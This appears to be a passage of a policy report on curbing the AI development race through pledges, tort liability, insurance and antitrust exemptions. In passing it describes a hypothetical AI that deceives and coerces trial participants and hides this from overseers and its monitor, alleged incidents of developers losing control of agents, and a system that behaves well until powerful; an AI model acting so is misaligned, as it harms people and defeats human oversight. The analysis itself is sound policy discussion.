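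The prize is so large that the other income hardly matters. Spread over the race, it is worth 100 per round at normal speed, so the approximate payoffs per round are:

- Two safe developers get 50 each.
- Two unsafe developers get 75 × (1 − r) each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything.
- An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 150 × (1 − r), and the safe one gets almost nothing.

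Two developers are better off both playing safe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But copying favours safe development only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), the cutoff above which safe play earns more against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With s at 1.5, the cutoffs are about 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the values of r into three ranges.

| Probability of losing everything | Better for the developers | What spreads without rules |
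|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Safe |

Only the middle range needs a rule. From 33% to 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but a developer needs more than 50% trust to choose it.

Han and colleagues first let a regulator slow down every unsafe developer. One sanction cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe developer. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range, but it also does so when the risk is below 33%, where developers do better without the rule. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers get 60 each and two safe ones get 50. A milder sanction that cuts speed by only 0.5 suppresses useful speed less but also works less well in the middle range.

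The alternative is a voluntary pledge, in which two developers can agree to develop safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. Its partner or an institution can then sanction a developer that signs and cheats, but not one that openly refuses to sign. However, most developers willing to pledge will also develop unsafely when racing against one that refuses.

At a risk of 60%, two developers that keep their pledges get 50 each. A developer that refuses gets only 30, because its rival speeds up too. It would get 60 if its rival stayed safe regardless, so the conditional pledge removes the reward for refusing. At a risk of 20%, two developers that refuse get 60 each, more than a pair that signs, so unsafe development spreads without anyone incurring a penalty.

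In the simulations, developers that openly refused the pledge dominated when risk was low, and those that kept it and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the middle range of risk. At a risk of 60%, the pledge led to less unsafe behaviour than peer sanctions without a pledge at most of the punishment strengths Han and colleagues tried. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports the same advantage for pledges over unconditional sanctions.

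The result depends heavily on who bears the risk. In the model, a setback costs the unsafe developer its earnings but does not harm the public. If each setback also harmed outsiders by as much as the developer lost, unsafe development would be better overall only when the risk was below 17%, instead of 33%. At risks between 17% and 33%, a developer would still refuse the pledge, leaving the public exposed to the danger.

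A developer that underestimates the risk can also stay out of the voluntary scheme, and its rival then races as well. A mandatory rule would cover that developer. The model therefore supports voluntary pledges most strongly where regulators can't measure the risk and failures mainly hurt the companies involved. It supports pledges much less as a way to prevent disasters that would also harm the public.

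SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly resemble the pledge scheme, since they punish companies for breaking their own frameworks. But each company writes its framework alone and must follow it even if its rivals promise nothing, so it has little reason to promise much restraint.

### Objections to regulation

A licensing agency could become a bottleneck. If a team of six needed two months to review a model, an agency with 36 reviewers could complete 36 reviews a year. That might be enough for the few companies at the frontier, but not for everyone who modifies a model. Amodei's outline would reduce the workload by covering only frontier companies and allowing licensed private testers. But if companies chose and paid their testers, the testers might compete by being lenient. The agency could assign testers to companies instead. It could also review urgent safety fixes first.

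Large companies might also use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Han and colleagues mention the concern that strict rules make it harder for start-ups to enter a market. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw an earlier Anthropic proposal for a slowdown as a possible business strategy, because it came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Limiting the rules to the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does, addresses the concern about start-ups, but such a law could still lock in the current order among the leaders. A designer could check for this by asking whether the rule burdens its supporters at least as much as the companies trailing them.

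The most common objection in the United States is that regulation would help China. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. If each new model made research 25% faster, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by about two to four months over six generations. If each new model doubled research speed, the delay would be six to nine months, which could use up the whole lead. The reply is convincing for the first few generations, but after that it depends on whether China slows down too.

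Rules can also become outdated. Better algorithms will weaken the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like any fixed limit on computing power, and a fixed fine of $1 million will deter less as the industry grows. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes. Amodei's outline would let an agency lengthen the waiting period itself. The rule could then keep up with the technology, but companies would have a reason to lobby the agency whenever a wait became expensive.

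## Making developers pay for harm through liability and insurance

Liability leaves it to developers to decide what is too dangerous and makes them pay if their systems harm somebody, whereas a regulator that limits the speed of AI development has to decide what is too dangerous in advance. In the United States, liability for such harm falls mainly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over injuries other than broken contracts.

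Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the fact that developers put other people at risk without paying for it, which economists call an externality. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would treat a danger to outsiders like a danger to itself. Weil adds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that under liability the government wouldn't need to know how to make a system safe, which even the leading developers don't yet know.

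### How much of the temptation liability removes

Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. A developer that would have to pay for all of that harm expects to lose an extra $10 billion by racing. In the running example, this liability works like an expected penalty of 1 unit. It lowers the temptation from 2 to 1 and the exposure from 3 to 2. Both are still positive, so racing remains the better choice whatever the other developer does.

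A developer also cannot pay more than it has. If a court could collect only $200 billion, the same added risk would cost the developer $2 billion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the money to pay what a court orders.

| Most that a court can collect | Expected cost of racing | Share of the $20 billion temptation | Added risk needed to remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
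| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 50% | 2 percentage points |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.5% | Impossible |

The limit also weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions against the worst outcomes. A safeguard that reduced a disaster's damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion would spare the public $700 billion, but the developer would save nothing because it would owe more than it could pay either way.

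Even the AI companies now worth more than $1 trillion might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, because their market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and the disaster would destroy many of those profits. If a company worth $1.5 trillion lost 80% of its value, a court could collect at most $300 billion, and the expected cost of liability would be $3 billion. The company could pay the full $1 trillion only if it kept at least two-thirds of its value.

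The shareholders' own loss of $1.2 trillion would also discourage racing, since a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $12 billion. However, they would suffer that loss without any lawsuit, and the example's payoffs already include it. High valuations therefore add less to liability's deterrent effect than they appear to. A company with large businesses outside AI would probably have more left for victims to claim. But a company could protect its assets from those claims by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns little, unless the law made the parent company pay.

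### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the full proposal, explains that this is hard because the person suing must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current US law, not building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution.

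Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. US courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts could put the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems in this category, or legislatures could tell them to.

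Strict liability discourages racing more than negligence does. Suppose reasonable precautions would cut the risk that racing adds from 1 percentage point to 0.4. Under negligence, a racer that takes those precautions owes nothing for harm from the remaining risk. Under strict liability with full payment, it still expects to pay $4 billion, which it can avoid only by slowing down. Weil wants a developer that is unsure about a system to consider waiting, say, six months for better safety tools, and strict liability gives it a reason to wait.

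Classifying AI as a product might not be enough to make developers pay for harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that strict product liability has moved closer to negligence. Someone who blames a product's design must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a frontier model, that may be as hard to prove as negligence.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law a smaller role than Weil does. By Weil's account, they see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only development whose risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise work that benefits the public. This reply depends on courts estimating harm roughly correctly, because if they regularly overestimated it, strict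 liability would also deter useful work.

Victims may also struggle to prove their case, because the developer often holds the records of what its system did. If they could prove it only half the time, the $10 billion expected cost would fall to $5 billion. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the defendant controlled the logs. A rule that presumed against the defendant when evidence was missing would give developers a reason to keep good logs.

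Several companies may have contributed to the same harm, for example if one trained a model, another adapted it and a third sold it. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Under other rules, each company pays only its own share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's new AI law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to fault. Joint and several liability makes victims more likely to be paid, but it can also leave the richest company paying most of the award even if another company was more reckless.

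### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for victims' losses, to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large to pay for afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests a catastrophe could easily have happened, the court would add the expected cost of that catastrophe to the damages.

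In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial. It recruits 100 people through deception and coercion, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system monitoring it. The drug causes each participant $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. The jury would estimate the risk based on what the developer should have known when it deployed the system.

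The calculation assumes a successful lawsuit. If a system this dangerous had only a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm that led to one, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $200 million. A court would have to multiply the award by ten to make the developer pay for the whole risk.

In the running example, racing creates $10 billion of expected harm and ordinary damages recover $2 billion, leaving $8 billion for punitive damages to cover. If racing also brings a 20% chance of a successful near-miss lawsuit, the punitive award has to be $40 billion. If the chance is 4%, the award has to be $200 billion, which is the most the developer can pay. If the chance is any lower, the developer can't pay the required award, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Even if the scheme works perfectly, the developer's expected liability is $10 billion, which is half the temptation to race.

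Current US law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed ordinary ones, but in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Courts also have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation than through the courts.

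Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely, and an expert who put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award in the clinical trial to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem with less information than a jury, which has seen how the system failed. Juries don't need to be exact, as long as their awards aren't too high or too low on average. But companies can pay only so much, which makes the average payment too low. An award that is much too high bankrupts the company and goes partly unpaid, so it can't fully offset the awards that are too low.

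A developer could also eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes making punitive damages depend on whether the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that small harms linked to catastrophe in this way might be hard to find.

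Liability can also discourage investigation, because a company that studies a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects. This is especially troubling when society relies on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

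### What insurers add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer would need cover before training a model, based on the model's expected capabilities, and again before deployment, based on test results. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy could proceed only if its investors supplied enough capital to cover the risk.

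Insurance makes the developer pay now for harm that might come later. It also bases the price on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than the developer's, which matters when a developer thinks its system is safe and would otherwise race. If the insurer expects racing to add one percentage point to the chance of a $200 billion loss, it should charge a developer that races at least $2 billion more.

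The insurer has to know who is racing, though. If it charges every developer the same premium, racing costs nothing extra, and the incentive not to race is weaker than with no insurance. An insurer can avoid this by inspecting developers, requiring tests as a condition of cover, or refusing to pay for breaches of an agreed limit, but such exclusions can leave victims unpaid. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident under a policy.

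The amount of cover is a tighter constraint. Weil said in 2024 that existing policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. An insurer with that limit would have reason to charge a racing developer only about $100 million more for the extra percentage point of risk. If insurers charged fast and slow developers similar premiums, or excluded catastrophic losses, compulsory insurance would not restrain the race.

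### What nuclear power shows

When the US government first offered licences for commercial nuclear power plants, utility companies largely stayed away because they could not get affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance and directed victims' claims to them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the Act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain.

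*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of liability coverage for a nuclear plant. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about another $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

The scheme shows that insurers can deal with rare, severe accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they carefully price the risk at each reactor site and have made a profit doing so. But they price only the risk they bear, and policy limits protect them from the largest losses. If an AI developer alone had to pay the full $13.5 billion from the first two layers, adding one percentage point of risk would raise its expected costs by only $135 million.

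Pooling liability has mixed effects on incentives. Suppose two AI developers agree to split the cost of any disaster, and one causes $100 billion of harm that it could have paid for alone. It pays only $50 billion, so the pool halves its financial reason to be careful. The other developer pays $50 billion for harm it didn't cause, which gives it a strong reason to watch its partner. The pool could restore the first developer's incentive by charging members according to their conduct. If the disaster instead caused $1 trillion of harm and each developer had $200 billion, both would lose everything. Pooling would then double what victims receive without changing what the developer at fault pays.

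Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson for AI. Capping a nuclear operator's liability leaves less danger unaddressed because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours a layered scheme like the nuclear one, partly to protect against insurers suddenly withdrawing, and notes that the government could demand something in return for its support.

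One such demand could be a fee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers according to the risk they create and return the money to the industry for research on reducing that risk. In the running example, a racer would pay an $8 billion fee on top of its $2 billion in expected damages, and the government could charge it before any near miss occurred. Somebody would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a government eager to support its own AI industry might set the fee too low.

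### Liability law in late 2026

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be.

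California may help to set one. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments, which is the argument for charging developers for externalities. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

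California relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so it would have to prove 4 million violations for the penalties to match the $20 billion temptation. Its other demands could matter far more, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, or to surrender profits from the alleged violations. Taking everything a developer gained by racing would remove the temptation, but it would be difficult for a court to separate those profits from the rest.

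*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Whether or not that is a good defence, the lawsuit's reach is limited because an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, which would slow down only if they expected the same treatment.

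At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who use its chatbot. Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office blames the harm on OpenAI's desire to "win the AI arms race" and asks the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability could affect decisions that a fine on the company would not, but the lawsuit concerns injuries to individual users.

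Several federal proposals would change liability law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. More bills may follow, since *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats were preparing proposals on company liability after winning both houses of Congress.

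*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Weil warns that courts sometimes read new safety rules as replacing tort claims. A clause stating that victims can still sue would prevent this.

Other proposals would create a safe harbour, which reduces liability for developers that meet a safety standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers could volunteer to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

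Such a trade discourages racing only if the certificate requires developers to keep to the limit. Suppose misuse lawsuits cost each developer an expected $5 billion. If only developers that keep to the limit can get the protection, the temptation falls from 2 to 1.5. If racers can get it too, the temptation stays at 2, and they don't pay for any extra misuse that their haste causes.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it reaches |
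|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Pending | Racing in part, through orders on development and testing |
| State lawsuits over chatbots | Pending | Harm to users |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced | Hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Draft reported in September | Racing in part, through the power to block models |
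| Colorado's law | Enacted | Discrimination |
| Ball's certification plan | Proposal | Misuse, and racing only if the certificate limits pace |

Measures that cover individual harms make racing more expensive if hasty development causes more of those harms, but they don't charge a developer for making its rivals hurry. In Weil's example, Chinese developers learn from a model that Meta has released openly, OpenAI speeds up in response, and OpenAI's system then injures someone. Weil considers it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable.

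### Disasters that no court survives, and developers abroad

If an AI disaster killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue. Weil's near-miss damages address this only when smaller failures are likely to come first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that developers would have too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that came without those earlier failures. Such a catastrophe could come from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause one.

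Courts may also be too slow. At the quarterly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, $10 billion of liability due in four years would deter racing about as much as $1.9 billion due today. Adding interest to the award would compensate for the time value of money but not for the chance that somebody wins the race before the payment is due. A legislature can help by settling the rules before the first case, because developers respond to the liability they expect. Compulsory insurance also helps, because the premium is due immediately.

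Liability is harder to enforce across borders. A country can let its citizens sue a foreign developer, but they may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. Suppose US law imposed an expected cost of 3.5 units on a domestic developer that raced and nothing on its foreign rival. The US developer would hold back regardless of what the rival did, and the rival would race because it would get 8 by racing and only 6 by holding back. The US developer would end up with 0, compared with 3 if both had raced. It might therefore move abroad or lobby against the law.

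Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments that develop AI themselves are even harder to deter through liability. Many are immune from lawsuits, and officials who don't pay damages themselves respond more to political pressure than to the size of an award.

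## Making an agreement between competitors lawful

Instead of waiting for a legislature or a court, frontier developers could agree on a limit among themselves. In the United States, however, such an agreement might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making deals that weaken competition. To a subscriber, AI companies agreeing to improve their models more slowly might look much like oil companies agreeing to pump less oil.

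Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on agreements between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of these agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them. Agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se too, and output includes the development of products as well as their sale.

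Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models has the form of an output restriction. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry. It is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

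### Why a stronger agreement is easier to attack

A promise to hold back works only if developers expect to be penalized for breaking it, so they have to add ways to detect and punish a breach. Felstead points out that these measures also help prove that the developers made a deal and what its terms were.

| Feature | How it supports restraint | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer knows what the others have promised | To show that rivals agreed, and on what |
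| Notice | Others learn quickly of a dangerous model or a breach | To show that rivals acted on each other's news |
| Verification | Each developer has more reason to trust the others | To show that everyone carried out the deal |
| Sanctions | Racing brings an expected penalty | To show that the promises were binding |

Suppose two developers follow their lawyers' advice and replace a detailed contract with public statements in favour of going slower. The expected penalty for racing is then zero, so racing remains the better choice. A contract with an expected penalty of 2.5 units would make restraint worthwhile if each developer's trust in the other were above 50%, but it would also give a plaintiff the terms in writing. If a court found the contract illegal, it would generally refuse to enforce the penalty, so the expected penalty would again be zero.

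Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Justice Department guidance on criminal antitrust cases, under which the agreement itself is the offence even if nobody acts on it. A developer that signed an agreement to slow down therefore could not avoid liability by racing anyway.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the Court would not let an industry decide otherwise for itself.

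The case for an AI pause is similar, since developers would have to argue in court that competition makes them careless. The precedent could hurt them even if they avoided the per se rule, because a court weighing the pause's benefits against its harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit.

Developers could reply that the per se rule should not apply. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply it because judges had little experience with the type of arrangement, or because the product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some restrictions, as sports teams must agree on the rules of play. Courts have no experience with AI pauses, which supports the first argument. The second is harder to make because developers already sell frontier models without a pause. Felstead adds that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers, because the risks are catastrophic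 and fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies.

### From pausing alone to a formal agreement

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on what the developers promise and to whom.

A developer that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Courts have also held that companies don't break it merely by watching each other and behaving alike. But the developer still takes a commercial risk, which is the exposure of 3 units in the example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked every developer to pause its training runs for six months, and none did.

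Under a common auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which tests everyone's models. If one company's model fails, the auditor notifies the others, and they stop work on similar models. The companies make no direct promises to each other, and independent tests that leave no room for discretion would help them argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, as in a coordinated restriction.

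The legal risk is greatest when developers sign a contract with each other to limit what they develop and supply. A court could condemn that as a plain output restriction without considering any safety justification.

A company's own decision can also become part of an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. The two could then be agreeing to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

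### When fear of a lawsuit is enough

Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead expects that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety tests would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. Companies may avoid these activities anyway, because even a successful defence can take years and the Justice Department isn't the only party that can sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can too, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

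This fear could deter small projects more than large ones, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose subscribers proved that a slowdown had cost them $4 billion. Two developers would then owe three times that, or $6 billion each if they split it evenly. With a 25% chance of losing, each would expect to pay $1.5 billion, or 0.15 units. Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint is worth 3 units to each, so the risk of damages alone would not outweigh the benefit of a working agreement. An injunction against the agreement would be far more serious, because the developers would go back to racing and lose all 3 units. By contrast, a joint safety test worth $20 million to each company would not justify even a 0.5% chance of a $6 billion judgment. Damages over a joint test would probably be much smaller, but a cautious lawyer can't promise that.

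There is some evidence that antitrust concerns keep companies from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that these concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses this as a case study because US companies share an interest in stopping Chinese laboratories from copying their models. It suggests that antitrust concerns can block cooperation even where the companies have no obvious reason to compete.

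Companies could also exaggerate the legal obstacle to excuse a lack of interest. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too, and much of its other evidence comes from off-the-record remarks. The companies have cooperated somewhat under existing law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They used only publicly released models, and Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

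### An inquiry and a bill

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. Early in 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other groups asked them to address AI security, but the agencies had issued no such guidance by the time Congress received a bill on the subject.

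Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced that bill on July 23, along with two members of the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect companies that share information about certain AI risks. A separate clause expressly covers agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. A coordinated slowdown therefore falls within the bill if it meets these conditions:

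- The agreement's exclusive purpose is to reduce one or more of the risks on the bill's list. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of it.
- Before the slowdown begins, the companies send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
- If somebody sues, the companies prove that they probably acted in good faith and for that exclusive purpose.

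The list of risks includes help with biological and other weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, theft of models by certain foreign states, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down. It also includes AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of these outcomes. So companies could probably agree to wait before using a new model to build its successor, but they could not rely on the bill for a slowdown meant to protect jobs. A general promise to go slower would also be hard to bring under the bill, because the notice has to name a specific danger.

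The exclusive-purpose test could be difficult to meet because every slowdown also saves the developers money. Suppose each developer gains 3 units from mutual restraint, 2.5 from a lower risk of disaster and 0.5 from spending less on computing power. A plaintiff could argue that this $5 billion saving was part of the purpose, and the developers would have to prove otherwise.

Developers would not need the government's approval. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice, so they could act quickly in an emergency. But it also doesn't require an expiry date or an independent evaluator. The information-sharing clause includes a reminder that price fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal. That reminder doesn't apply to the slowdown clause, where only the exclusive-purpose test guards against such deals.

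The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a slowdown by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that thought a slowdown would help China might make that argument, so the bill would better protect an agreement that the administration was willing to tolerate.

### A request for a waiver and a lawsuit

In his September 12 essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government could mediate these conversations between companies or simply allow them. A waiver limited to conversations might not cover a binding agreement that came out of them.

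Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed the same day. Altman later wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The administration's response was hostile. On September 15, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and left AI policy to President Trump. Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. A "moat" here is an advantage that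 keeps competitors out of a market.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In Buist v. Anthropic, they allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

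*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety's sake, but object to the companies doing so together. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs' complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's unwillingness to wait for one as evidence of intent. A company that asks whether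 cooperation is lawful may therefore create evidence against itself.

The statements seem weak as proof of a binding deal because they don't show what anyone promised or for how long. Courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors. The plaintiffs' best fact may be confirmation from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, so much would depend on what they discussed. A signed limit with inspections and penalties would have given the plaintiffs a much easier case.

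It is unclear how far the lawsuit has progressed since September. Even if the companies win, the lawsuit could make them more cautious about negotiating, especially if they first have to hand over records of their conversations.

### What each remedy would permit

Proposals to reduce the legal risk differ in what they would allow and in who could still sue.

| Remedy | What it would permit | Remaining legal risk |
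|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Types of cooperation that the agencies describe in advance | States and private plaintiffs could still sue, and the agencies could change their policy |
| Business review letter | A specific proposal that the Justice Department has examined | Other plaintiffs could still sue, and the department could change its mind |
| Broader cooperative research law | Pauses linked to a defined danger, if a court finds them reasonable | Anyone could still sue, but not under the per se rule |
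| Narrow exemption | Information sharing and slowdowns that meet its conditions | Companies would have to prove that they qualified |
| Statutory mandate | Whatever pause the law requires | Complying would not violate antitrust law |

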